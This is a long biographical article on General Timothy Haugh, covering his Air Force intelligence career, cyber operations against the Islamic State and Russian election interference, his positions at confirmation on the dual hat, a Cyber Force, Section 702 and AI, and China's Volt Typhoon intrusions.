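# General Timothy Haugh: career, command of the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, and removal

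## From intelligence officer to deputy commander of U.S. Cyber Command, 1991–2024

Timothy D. Haugh is a retired U.S. Air Force general who was the nineteenth director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the fourth commander of U.S. Cyber Command. He held both posts from February 2024 until April 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed him. Haugh, who comes from Hughesville, Pennsylvania, served for more than thirty years and is now a distinguished fellow in security studies, according to Georgetown University's *Timothy Haugh*.

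The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, has two missions. Its signals intelligence mission is to collect foreign communications and other electronic signals and report what it learns to American leaders and military forces. Its cybersecurity mission is to protect the government's most sensitive networks, along with weapons systems and the companies that build them. Haugh described both missions in his 2023 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh, USAF*. The NSA's director works under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security and the Director of National Intelligence.

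U.S. Cyber Command is the military command that runs and defends the Pentagon's networks, carries out cyber operations abroad, and supports the commands that fight in particular regions. Its commander answers directly to the Secretary of Defense. Since the command's creation in 2009, one officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual hat. That officer is also chief of the Central Security Service, which ties the NSA to the armed services' interception and codebreaking units. Officials and legislators have argued for years over whether one person should lead both Cyber Command and the NSA, and Haugh had to take a position on this at his confirmation.

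### Intelligence and cyber posts, 1991–2016

Haugh earned a degree in Russian studies at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania and received his commission there in 1991 through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC). His official U.S. Air Force biography, *General Timothy D. Haugh*, lists twenty later posts, thirteen of them before he joined Cyber Command.

| Dates | Post | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
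| Jun–Dec 1992 | Student, Signals Intelligence Officer Course, Goodfellow Air Force Base, Texas | Training |
| Jan 1993–Sep 1995 | Flight commander, 301st Intelligence Squadron, Misawa, Japan | Signals intelligence |
| Oct 1995–Jul 1998 | Commander, Detachment 2, 544th Intelligence Group, Sabana Seca, Puerto Rico | Signals intelligence |
| Aug 1998–Jun 2001 | Chief, Information Operations Technology Integration, Air Intelligence Agency, Texas | Information operations staff |
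| Jun 2001–Jun 2004 | Information operations project officer, Air Force headquarters, the Pentagon | Information operations staff |
| Jul 2004–Sep 2005 | Student, Naval Postgraduate School, California | Master's in joint information operations |
| Sep 2005–Jun 2007 | Director of intelligence, Air Force Special Operations Forces, Florida | Intelligence for special operations |
| Jun 2007–Jun 2009 | Commander, 315th Network Warfare Squadron, Fort Meade, Maryland | Cyber operations |
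| Jul 2009–Jun 2010 | Student, Industrial College of the Armed Forces, Washington | Master's in national resource strategy |
| Jun 2010–Jun 2011 | Chief, Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR) Division, 609th Air Operations Center, Al Udeid, Qatar | Intelligence for air operations |
| Jul 2011–Jul 2013 | Commander, 318th Information Operations Group, Texas | Cyber and information operations |
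| Jul 2013–Jun 2014 | Assistant vice commander, Air Force ISR Agency, Texas | Intelligence management |
| Jun 2014–May 2016 | Commander, 480th ISR Wing, Virginia | Intelligence analysis |

Haugh's early units intercepted signals. He spent the next seven years in "information operations", a looser term that he explained in a 2022 interview, The Record's *One-on-one with the Air Force's cyber chief*, as trying to affect how an adversary behaves through public statements, direct messages or other means. From 2005 his jobs alternated between intelligence and cyber work. As a special operations intelligence chief, his job was to tell raiding forces what they would find. In the two years before Cyber Command existed, his network warfare squadron worked inside computer networks from Fort Meade, where the NSA is based. In Qatar he ran the division that decides where surveillance aircraft look and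 what happens to the results. The 318th developed and tested cyber tactics and trained people in them, and the 480th turned the imagery and signals that aircraft and drones collected into intelligence.

His commands also grew in the usual order, from a squadron to a group of several squadrons to a wing. He rose through the ranks steadily but not especially fast. Sixteenth Air Force's *Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh* lists his promotions as effective in September 2002 for major, March 2006 for lieutenant colonel and August 2011 for colonel. In his answers to the Senate, Haugh called himself "a career intelligence officer", which fits the table, though by 2016 he had also commanded two units that did cyber work.

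### Joint Task Force Ares

In 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter directed Cyber Command to make the Islamic State the target of its first major combat operation. Carter told senators that the aims were to interrupt the group's command and control, its movement of money, its hold over the population and its recruiting abroad (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *CYBERCOM's First Combat Operation*). The unit for the job was Joint Task Force Ares, whose origins Martelle (2018) reconstructed from declassified orders of May and June 2016 in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. The orders directed the task force to build and use malware against the group's networks, computers and phones, with no geographical limit.

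Haugh arrived in June as the first deputy commander, under General Edward Cardon. He was a colonel until his promotion to brigadier general took effect on 2 November. By then the task force had a plan, Operation Glowing Symphony. It also had a new commander, Paul Nakasone, the Army general whom Haugh would later succeed at the NSA.

*How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (WNYC, 2019), which draws on NPR's interviews with participants, gives the fullest account of the operation. A Marine reservist, identified only as Neil, had noticed that the Islamic State managed its worldwide media through ten core accounts and servers. The task force sent phishing emails and gained access when someone clicked on one. The operators then worked towards administrators' accounts, where their activity would look like that of ordinary IT staff, planting back doors and collecting passwords as they went.

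The ten servers were a difficult target because they were in countries around the world and also held the data of people who had nothing to do with the war. "We were only going to touch that little sliver of the adversary space," Haugh told NPR. To persuade the Pentagon and Congress that this was possible, the task force spent months on small missions, deleting Islamic State files from servers that also held things like hospital records. The success of these missions opened the way to targets outside Iraq and Syria. In an exchange that evidently involved Haugh, a senior officer asked Neil how big the operation could go. Neil said it could go global, and the officer told him to write it down for Cardon.

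So the deputy's job included passing operators' ideas up the chain of command and winning approval in Washington. Charles Moore, a retired lieutenant general who later preceded Haugh as Cyber Command's deputy commander, said in The Record's *Biden's Cyber Command and NSA nominee seen as a pick for continuity* that Haugh's briefings impressed senior officials enough for them to invite him to National Security Council meetings, some at cabinet level. Moore called this unusual for an officer in the post Haugh held then. The meetings mattered because other agencies could formally object to a mission and push the decision up to the cabinet. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* describes deliberations so long that they delayed some missions.

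The operation was authorised on 8 November 2016. On the first night, four teams at Fort Meade logged in as the Islamic State's media staff, changed their passwords and deleted their folders. One account's security question was the name of a pet, and an analyst who had watched its owner for a year knew that he always answered 1-2-5-7. Later the task force began causing slow downloads, failed logins and dropped connections, which were meant to look like ordinary computer trouble and to make the group's members blame one another. Haugh left in June 2017, while the operation was still running.

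U.S. Cyber Command judged Operation Glowing Symphony a success in its heavily redacted *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING*, rating all but two of the indicators it evaluated green. Those indicators measured how well the teams carried out their tasks, which is an easier standard to meet than harming the Islamic State. The command also concluded that the operation had used up the group's time and resources and disrupted its media. Three people who knew the after-action reports told NPR that most of the media servers were down six months later and that the group had failed to rebuild them. NPR also counted the end of the group's magazine *Dabiq* among the results, but its last issue came out in July 2016, before Glowing Symphony began.

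Carter was much less impressed. In an October 2017 essay for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, he wrote that Cyber Command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques" against the Islamic State. He also complained that intelligence agencies tended to delay or block whatever was useful because they wanted to keep collecting intelligence. He had left office in January 2017, so he saw only about the first ten weeks of the operation. But in a June 2017 New York Times report, excerpted by Small Wars Journal, American officials called the results a consistent disappointment because the group could quickly restore what the teams froze or altered.

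The one piece of outside data comes from Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University, who tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter from February 2016 to April 2017. Martelle points out that this activity rose and fell in cycles until November 2016, then dropped sharply and did not recover. The timing fits Glowing Symphony, but this is a correlation on one platform in one language, during months when Twitter was also suspending extremist accounts and the Islamic State was losing territory. The operation probably did disrupt the group's media for some months, but nobody has publicly separated its share of the decline from that of other causes.

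### The Cyber National Mission Force and the 2018 midterms

From June 2017 to June 2018, Haugh was Cyber Command's director of intelligence, whose staff supplies the command's planners with information on adversaries and targets. Before Glowing Symphony, that staff had worked with Ares to get the intelligence agencies to watch for the operation's effects. Haugh then led the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of the command that tracks and disrupts foreign hackers who threaten the country, until August 2019.

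Nakasone, who had just become head of the NSA and Cyber Command, began by reviewing what Russia had done before the 2016 presidential election. For the 2018 midterms he formed a joint team modelled on Ares, called the Russia Small Group, rather than use the headquarters that already handled cyber operations for U.S. European Command, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents which shed new light* (2020). Haugh led the team for Cyber Command, and Anne Neuberger, then Nakasone's senior policy adviser, led it for the NSA.

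The group started from the outcome it wanted and then looked for whoever had the power to bring it about. Jon Darby, a former NSA director of operations, told The Record that the group asked who could actually do something and how it could inform other parts of the government that had the authority to act. The NSA could watch Russian operators, Cyber Command could act against them abroad, and agencies such as the FBI had domestic powers that the NSA and Cyber Command lacked.

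The campaign became visible in October 2018, when people working for the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" that posed as Americans online, began receiving warnings by text, email and pop-up message, according to The Conversation's *US military steps up cyberwarfare effort*. The day before the election, Haugh's force published samples of Russian malware on VirusTotal, a Google-owned site where security researchers share suspicious files. Jason Kikta, then a Marine major on the force, recalled in The Record's *As Cyber Command evolves, its novel malware alert system fades away* that Haugh wanted to show the public something concrete. Kikta suggested posting the malware online and announcing it on Twitter, and Haugh asked whether they could put it on VirusTotal. On election day, Cyber Command cut the Internet Research Agency off from the internet, according to several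 U.S. officials cited in Nakashima (2019), *U.S. Cyber Command Operation Disrupted Internet Access of Russian Troll Factory*.

Senators of both parties gave the command much of the credit for a quiet election. *U.S. Cyber Force Credited With Helping Stop Russia From Undermining Midterms* (Nakashima, 2019) reports that Republican Mike Rounds told Nakasone at a February 2019 hearing that the smooth vote was no coincidence. He may have been right, but the election could also have been quiet because Russia made less of an effort that year, and the senators had no comparison to offer. The blackout alone could not have done much lasting damage. The troll farm worked all year round, as Axios' *Reading Cyber Command's message to Russia* (2019) pointed out, so taking it offline for a day mainly sent a signal.

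Gavin Wilde, a Russia specialist from the NSA who served in the group in 2018 and 2020, told The Record in the week of Haugh's first confirmation hearing that the election had forced the NSA and Cyber Command to work more closely than they might otherwise have managed. He credited his colleague Haugh with making action against foreign hackers "culturally acceptable" at the NSA and in parts of the government that were not used to working with Cyber Command. The team continued after the midterms, though the two organisations renamed and adjusted it. William Hartman, Haugh's successor at the Cyber National Mission Force, co-led it for the 2020 election, and Brigadier General Victor Macias did so in 2022. Haugh was in command during the 2024 election.

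### Hunt forward missions

The malware that Haugh published had come from hunt forward missions, which were a new kind of deployment. U.S. Cyber Command sends a hunt forward team only when a country requests one. The Cyber National Mission Force staffs all of these missions, and the command's *Cyber 101* defines the work as strictly defensive. The team works on site with the host country's own specialists, searching its networks for intruders and for weaknesses that an intruder could use. U.S. Cyber Command's *U.S. conducts first Hunt Forward Operation in Lithuania* (2022) describes a team that spent three months on national defence systems and the foreign ministry's networks.

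If the team finds malware, it takes samples home with the host's permission, and the command shares them with other agencies and with companies. When the command also publishes a sample on VirusTotal, antivirus firms automatically download it, write signatures that recognise it, and send those to their customers. The hackers then have to replace the tool.

The first missions, in 2018, went to Ukraine, Montenegro and North Macedonia because Russian hackers might already be using tools there that they could later turn on American election systems. The best-known mission to these countries came in October 2019, after Haugh had left the force, when a team went to Podgorica, Montenegro, to investigate signs that hackers had got into government networks. In *How to Compete in Cyberspace*, Nakasone and Sulmeyer (2020) wrote that a "mass inoculation of millions of systems" followed, a phrase highlighted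 in Lawfare's commentary, also titled *How to Compete in Cyberspace*. Antivirus updates do reach millions of machines, but the figure does not show how many of them would have been attacked.

The published samples are the best independent evidence for any of the work Haugh led in these years, because outsiders could download and check them. Some later samples had links to APT28, the Russian group that broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016. The deployments also spread. Nakasone later counted more than 50 to 24 countries, covering 77 networks, Task & Purpose reported. In early 2022, a team in Kyiv helped discover and analyse WhisperGate, malware disguised as ransomware that wiped Ukrainian government computers.

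The force stopped posting publicly in 2022 and moved to sharing with companies through a programme called Under Advisement, which carries far more detail. Current and former members told The Record that the force still uploads samples without announcing them. But one former member thought the change had removed some accountability, because the public posts had revealed more than what senators hear in private.

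### Sixteenth Air Force and the deputy's post

Haugh took command of Twenty-Fifth Air Force, the service's intelligence organisation, in August 2019. He became a major general on 30 August and a lieutenant general on 11 October. The second promotion came with a new post as the first commander of Sixteenth Air Force, which the Air Force formed that month by merging the Twenty-Fifth with Twenty-Fourth Air Force, its cyber organisation. Darby said the appointment "caught a lot of people's attention", coming so soon after Haugh had become a major general. By the time Haugh took over the Cyber National Mission Force, Moore had already picked him out as the Air Force's contender to run Cyber Command and the NSA one day, because he could see nobody else in the service with a background in both intelligence and cyber.

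Sixteenth Air Force combined cyber operations, intelligence and surveillance, electronic warfare, information operations and weather forecasting, with more than 44,000 people in nine wings. Haugh told The Record that each of these had been excellent separately and that the aim was to make them work together, for instance by using intelligence about an adversary to shape a message aimed at it. He supplied cyber forces to Cyber Command, ran a headquarters that planned cyber operations for European Command among others, and answered to the NSA's director for the Air Force's codebreaking and interception. Nakasone led both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual hat, so Haugh worked for him in both capacities for almost three years.

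Much of the work was more routine. Sixteenth Air Force ran the Air Force's networks, and by Haugh's account the number of people using them remotely rose from about 10,000 to 300,000 overnight when the pandemic came. Cyber Command wanted its teams fully staffed with qualified people so that they could deploy, rest and retrain in a normal cycle, but Haugh would not say when the Air Force would meet that goal. He thought the Air Force could train people but had trouble keeping enough of them.

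Haugh saw the same shortage from Cyber Command's side as its deputy commander. Low readiness there had become serious enough for Congress to consider a separate Cyber Force. The Air Force's list says he left San Antonio and became deputy in August 2022, but The Record says he succeeded Moore in October. The Air Force's list is the better authority for when the assignment began, and Moore most likely handed over some weeks after Haugh's posting officially started. Haugh was still deputy in May 2023, when President Joe Biden nominated him to replace Nakasone.

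## Confirmation, and Haugh's positions on disputed questions

Haugh appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 12 July 2023 and the Senate Armed Services Committee on 20 July, because the job covers both an intelligence agency and a military command. The first hearing went easily for him apart from some sharp questions about surveillance, according to The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command nominee says Section 702 is ‘irreplaceable’*. The Senate did not approve him until 19 December, because two senators blocked the vote over disputes with the Pentagon that predated his nomination.

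The Senate normally approves military promotions in large batches by unanimous consent, so a single objector can nearly halt the process. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, did this for most of 2023 to protest the Pentagon's policy of paying travel costs for troops who go to another state for an abortion. On 1 November a colleague asked the Senate to approve Haugh individually, and Tuberville objected (Congressional Record, 2023). In early December he let hundreds of lower-ranking promotions proceed but kept blocking those to four stars, the rank Haugh's new post required.

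By then Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had a hold of his own. Wyden (2023), in *Nomination of Lieutenant General Timothy Haugh*, told the Senate on 30 November that he had been trying since 2021 to publish which Defense Department agencies bought Americans' personal data from commercial sellers. The department had given him the answer in March 2021 but marked it as restricted, and that August it refused to lift the restriction. With Haugh's promotion pending, Wyden narrowed his request to two yes-or-no questions, whether the NSA bought Americans' location data and whether it bought their web browsing records. The Washington Times (2023) reported that an intelligence advisory panel had praised the NSA for preferring to filter out unnecessary information on Americans before collecting data, but that did not answer either question.

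Nakasone, who was still director, replied on 11 December that the NSA did buy browsing data without warrants, according to Engadget's *NSA admits to buying Americans’ web browsing data from brokers without warrants*. Wyden (2026) later recalled in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance* that the agency's policy was not to buy or use location data. Wyden lifted his hold on 19 December and later wrote to the Director of National Intelligence that the department had cleared the information only because of the hold. The timing supports his claim, since the department had refused for more than two years and then gave way within two weeks.

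The Record's *Senate confirms Biden’s pick for Cyber Command, NSA* reported that Tuberville dropped the rest of his objections on the same day. The Senate then approved Haugh and the ten other remaining four-star nominees in a 2023 voice vote, according to Axios' *Senate confirms final military promotions after Tuberville's blockade* (2023). Haugh took office in February 2024, after a change-of-command ceremony.

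Haugh stated his views most fully in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2023. Nominees have good reason to be careful in such answers, and he often was. But he took a clear side on two of the four disputes below, the dual hat and the Cyber Force.

### The dual hat

Haugh wanted one officer to keep leading both the NSA and Cyber Command, mainly because the two organisations work inside the same foreign networks and often want different things from them.

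Suppose the NSA has spent two years inside a server that a foreign intelligence service uses, reading its hackers' messages. Cyber Command learns that those hackers will attack an American port within days. Wiping the server is the quickest way to stop them and would probably work, but the NSA would lose the messages. The hackers would also try to find out how the Americans got in, so the NSA might lose the use of the same method elsewhere. With separate leaders, the NSA's director would argue for waiting and Cyber Command's commander for acting, and someone above them would have to decide. Under the dual hat, one officer holds both jobs and answers for both results. He knows what the source is worth and how urgent the threat is, and he can look for a third option, such as entering by another route or warning the port.

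Haugh called this "perhaps the most critical advantage of the dual hat". He also expected that splitting the two roles would slow information sharing, put intelligence sources at greater risk, and complicate work with allies that run their own interception and cyber operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Nominee to Lead NSA and CYBERCOM* reported that he argued at the hearing that a single leader gave the two organisations "greater speed and agility".

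He could also cite a study that the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence commissioned in 2022 under Joseph Dunford, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By Haugh's account, Dunford's group found that the dual hat brought the country substantial benefits, and that new agreements had dealt with concerns about structure, budgets and oversight. These agreements included rules under which one organisation repays the other's costs. The Secretary, the Director and the serving chairman then agreed to keep the arrangement. This is strong support, though it came from inside the system under review.

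The committee's questions to Haugh raised the critics' concerns, including whether the two jobs are too much for one person. Haugh replied that each organisation has its own leadership team and staff. That addresses daily management, but it is in tension with his main argument for the dual hat, that one person understands both sides of a hard decision, because that person needs enough time to understand both.

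Senators also suspected that one mission would crowd out the other. They asked about Cyber Command using up NSA accesses for military purposes, which destroys their intelligence value, and about military operations drawing objections because they would endanger intelligence collection. The second worry was partly cultural. The NSA prizes staying hidden, so it builds expensive tools and prepares slowly, whereas a commander in wartime may need to hit a target at short notice with tools he is willing to lose. This raised the question of whether an officer who had spent his career in intelligence would make that choice often enough. Haugh repeated that a single informed decision-maker could protect sources and set priorities, but this did not address which mission such a person would tend to favour. Ash Carter had complained that intelligence agencies held back the campaign against the Islamic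 State, even though one officer already led both organisations at the time. Other agencies could object to missions too, so his complaint does not show that the dual hat failed, only that having one leader did not guarantee speed.

Another objection to the dual hat is that it concentrates power. Haugh stressed that the officer who holds both posts answers to both the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. But those two can settle only the disagreements that reach them, and an officer who runs both missions can settle a disagreement between them without going to either superior. Haugh saw that as the advantage of the arrangement. Critics would rather have two officials argue the case before a superior, even if it takes longer, because an argument brings out mistakes that one person might miss.

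Haugh's position on the dual hat has prevailed so far. After his removal, the opening speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing credited the arrangement with keeping cyber and intelligence work closely integrated through the change. In March 2026 the Senate voted 71–29 to put Joshua Rudd in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026).

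### A separate Cyber Force

The armed services recruit most of Cyber Command's troops, give them their initial training and decide where they serve next. Supporters of a Cyber Force want a new military service to take over that work.

Haugh preferred the model of U.S. Special Operations Command, which draws its people from the existing services but has some powers of its own to buy equipment, set training standards and control money. Congress had recently given Cyber Command similar powers. The most important was "enhanced budget control", which let its commander direct the money for cyber teams, their headquarters and their tools. The command would first be able to use these powers fully in fiscal year 2024. Haugh argued that creating a new service before these powers had time to improve readiness would be "premature". He also thought it would cost a lot and set back readiness over the next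 three to five years. In the meantime, he wanted the services to fill cyber posts more reliably, keep people in cyber teams for at least two tours in a row, improve their courses, and offer similar incentives to stay.

The other side's best argument is that all of those remedies depend on the services. Budget control does not let the commander decide whom the Army promotes or when the Navy moves a trained hacker back to a ship. Haugh himself said the services would continue to handle assignment and initial training, yet he told the committee that he did not need more authority over personnel. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) reject the idea that creating a new service would be a judgment on Cyber Command's performance. This is a fair point, since even a very well-run command can only use the people the services send it.

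The disagreement is about whether money and standards are enough to change how the services behave, or whether someone else has to manage the careers of cyber personnel. In 2023 Haugh wanted to wait and see, which was reasonable when the powers were new but has become harder to defend with each year that the shortage has lasted. In June 2026 members of both parties were still frustrated that the services chronically failed to supply people ready for the work, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, told Defense One that new threats "demand a change to our current approach", as quoted in the Association of Defense Communities' *Gillibrand Pushes for 'Cyber Force' Under Army* (2026).

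Gillibrand proposed placing the new service under the Army, much as the Space Force sits under the Air Force. The Armed Services Committee rejected her amendment by 14 to 13, with nine Democrats and four Republicans in favour. Opponents mainly argued that Congress should first see a feasibility study from the National Academies, due later in 2026. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the committee's cyber panel, also thought that AI was changing the work itself. That is a serious reason for delay, because a service designed now may soon have the wrong number of people.

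An independent commission had published a plan earlier that month for a service of 33,000 troops, 20,000 of them on active duty, at a cost of up to $11 billion. *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026) gives a slightly lower cost for what appears to be the same plan, and estimates that it would take at least a year to carry out. These figures support Haugh's warning about expense. They provide less evidence about his other warning, that the upheaval would make readiness worse before it got better, and nobody can test that without creating the service.

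The committee's bill did not include a Cyber Force, but Gillibrand's office promised to keep pushing for one. The bill would merge two rival Pentagon cyber roles under a new under secretary. By September the military was reorganising its cyber forces anyway, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approved the rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it, for up to a year at a time, but it did not approve each target. The law forbade agencies to target Americans, or to target a foreigner in order to collect an American's communications. But when a foreigner under surveillance exchanged messages with an American,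 the government collected the American's messages too. Agencies could search the collected data for a particular American's calls, emails and texts without a warrant.

Haugh told the Intelligence Committee that Section 702 was "absolutely essential" and "an irreplaceable authority". He added that every item in the president's daily intelligence briefing that drew on signals intelligence reflected Section 702 in some way. In his written answers he credited the law with critical intelligence on terrorism, hacking, spies and drug trafficking. He also said that, as safeguards, the Justice Department reviewed every targeting decision the NSA made and the agency had to report its mistakes.

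These safeguards mostly concern the choice of foreign targets, but the senators worried most about searches for Americans. On that issue, Haugh deferred to the NSA's leaders. Asked what would happen if Congress renewed the law without limiting such searches, he wrote that he had "limited familiarity" with the issue in his current job. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, had received a similar reply before the first hearing and told Haugh there that it was not good enough. Haugh promised to make the subject his first priority if confirmed. He was more definite on encryption, promising Wyden that the NSA would not weaken it for Americans.

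Haugh had been running military cyber operations rather than the NSA's surveillance, but he knew enough to list situations in which the separate rules for data the NSA collects under a presidential order already allowed searches for Americans without probable cause. These included cases where the person had consented, was a hostage abroad or appeared to be the victim of foreign hackers. As a nominee to lead the NSA, he could have said whether he thought a similar list would work for Section 702.

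Civil-liberties groups want officials to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. They argue that the government would need a court's approval to tap an American directly, and should not escape that requirement because it picked up the same messages while watching someone else. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* describes the warrant rule as a common-sense reform with support in both parties. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the centre also says the FBI, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center "routinely" search for Americans' messages.

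The committee asked Haugh about the hardest case for a warrant rule. When the NSA sees foreign hackers breaking into an American company, it may search data it already holds for the company's addresses to find out what the hackers took and warn the company. No judge could find probable cause against the company, because it has done nothing wrong. The committee asked whether a rule could allow these searches while requiring a court order for investigations, and Haugh replied that he could judge this better once in office. Such an exception would remove much of the practical objection to a warrant rule, but it would leave a disagreement of principle over whether looking up an American in that data is a new intrusion or just a use of lawful intelligence.

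Haugh's praise for the law does not settle whether searches for Americans need a warrant, because they could still need one even if the collection is irreplaceable. His figure on the daily briefing shows how widely analysts used Section 702, but not how often a search for an American mattered.

Congress extended Section 702 briefly at the end of 2023 and renewed it for two years in April 2024. When that renewal ran out in April 2026, legislators could agree only on two brief extensions. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats turned against renewal, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The House voted down another extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for tighter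 limits on surveillance, had predicted the lapse in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed, so the lapse has not yet shown whether it is "irreplaceable", as Haugh called it. The special court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, existing orders remain valid until they expire. Companies that refuse to cooperate can still face contempt proceedings. Once the orders expire, the government will generally have to go to the court for each target separately and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

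That test could come on 17 March 2027, when the current authority expires. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing in November 2026 to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Wyden opposed a renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to winning them.

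### Artificial intelligence in cyber operations

Cyber Command had grown out of the NSA's culture of slow, careful, hidden work, and the Armed Services Committee wondered whether that was the wrong starting point. Its theory was that AI might let a small number of operators attack at far greater speed and scale if they used well-known tools against known weaknesses and cared less about being noticed.

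Haugh agreed about the potential but did not take up the proposal. He expected AI to help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software, gain access to networks, and speed up many parts of an operation. He called it a "force multiplier" for defenders that would help them hunt for intruders, respond to breaches and install fixes. The command was already using commercial AI tools to analyse malware, and he thought the command and the NSA largely had the data they needed. He wrote that AI "could be a disruptive technology change". The committee had asked when to expect these effects, but he gave no date.

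His answer on adversaries was less detailed. He wrote that China and Russia were pursuing AI for military decisions, weapons and autonomous vehicles, and that China had built a strong base in the field. He did not mention how AI might help their hackers, the threat closest to his own job.

By late 2026 his general expectations looked right, but he seemed to have been too cautious about how soon they would be met. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are good enough at finding weaknesses in software that the company restricts who may use them. In its November 2026 announcement of Mythos 5.2, it invited cybersecurity and biomedical organisations to apply for access and offered the public a version with stronger safeguards. In June a congressional official had already cited "a world of Mythos" as a reason to reorganise the Pentagon's cyber offices. Cyber Command raised its budget request for its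 "AI for Cyber Operations" effort from $5 million for the 2026 financial year to $138 million for 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. The command said it needed the larger sum to spot and answer threats faster than people can alone.

The committee's question about stealth is still open, and AI makes it more pressing. An AI system that can attack many targets quickly may also expose many intelligence sources quickly. The officer who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command would then have less time to weigh attacks against the sources they could expose, which Haugh considered the best reason for one person to hold both jobs.

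## Fourteen months leading the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command

Haugh took over from Nakasone on 2 February 2024, according to SecurityWeek. *Posture Statement of General Timothy D Haugh* (2024), which he gave the Senate Armed Services Committee on 10 April, reports 22 hunt forward deployments to 17 countries during 2023, when Nakasone was still in charge. It also reports that the command's new budget powers would cover more than $2 billion.

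Haugh ranked China as the top threat. He wrote that it had the world's largest cyber workforce and that its hackers were pre-positioning in American infrastructure, or gaining hidden access in peacetime to systems they could disrupt in a later crisis. The China Outcomes Group, a joint NSA and Cyber Command team, oversaw the work against them. Haugh cited the group as an example of what the dual hat made possible, but did not say whether he or Nakasone had created it.

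### Volt Typhoon

Companies noticed the pre-positioning campaign, which American officials call Volt Typhoon, before the government did. According to the transcript in Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 1*, Haugh told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 25 March 2025 that industry had brought "anomalous activity" to the intelligence agencies, which then worked out what the threat was and who was behind it.

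One of the few victims to speak publicly is the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people that supplies nothing important to the government or the military. In November 2023, before Haugh took command, the FBI told the utility's general manager, Nick Lawler, that Chinese hackers were in its network and that it was one of 200 victims. CBS News reported the case in *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, which draws on a later interview with Haugh.

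The hackers got in through a weakness in a firewall, the device that filters traffic between a network and the internet. Such weaknesses remain when the owner has not installed an update, or when the device is too old for its maker to still issue them. Once inside, they did not install malware, which might have raised an alarm. They stole login details and posed as an employee. Haugh said they then tried to lie dormant and did not spend time collecting intelligence.

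Security specialists call this way of hiding "living off the land". William Hartman, Haugh's deputy and then his acting successor, explained it at a hearing in April 2025 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). Ordinary antivirus software has little to find because the intruders use real accounts and legitimate programs. Defenders have to notice odd behaviour instead, such as an engineer's account logging in at three in the morning from a computer she never uses.

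With Lawler's permission, federal investigators watched the hackers for a while before shutting them out. CBS News reported that control of the water system would have let them poison the supply, but they never got that far.

Haugh saw nothing in Littleton that would profit China economically and no foreign intelligence to collect, so he concluded that "the only value would be for use in a crisis or a conflict". He argued that if the United States and China were close to war in the Indo-Pacific, trouble with water and power at home would divert American attention and resources and slow the military's mobilisation.

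This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out some possibilities. The hackers may have found Littleton by chance. Haugh himself believes that China probably scans millions of American devices every day, and anyone who searches that widely for a faulty firewall will break into whatever happens to be behind it. The hackers may also have wanted to use the network to make a later attack elsewhere seem to come from Massachusetts, but then it would have carried traffic, which does not fit hackers who lay dormant. Chance discovery is harder to rule out. It is consistent with Haugh's account of the campaign's purpose, since the hackers kept their access, but it weakens his further claim that "every target is on the list".

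Senator Mike Rounds told CBS News that he thought China wanted to deter the United States from joining a fight. It could, for example, threaten chaos on Wall Street if Washington intervened. Haugh's explanation fits the hackers' secrecy better, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. These hackers took great care to hide, and China denies hacking American critical infrastructure. However, China could keep the access hidden for years and reveal it in a crisis.

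The NSA and Cyber Command could not simply enter these networks and remove the hackers. By Haugh's count, private companies control 99 per cent of the country's critical infrastructure, so his agencies shared what they knew and helped companies and other departments pursue the intruders. Cyber Command went further in Guam, the Pacific island territory that houses major American bases. In Haugh's last six months it signed six research agreements with infrastructure organisations there. Hartman said the agreements had reduced the threat to those organisations by about 25 per cent, but this was the command's own estimate and he did not explain how it was made. Cyber Command also agreed with the Coast Guard that each could reinforce the other, which would help protect ports.

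### Salt Typhoon and deterrence

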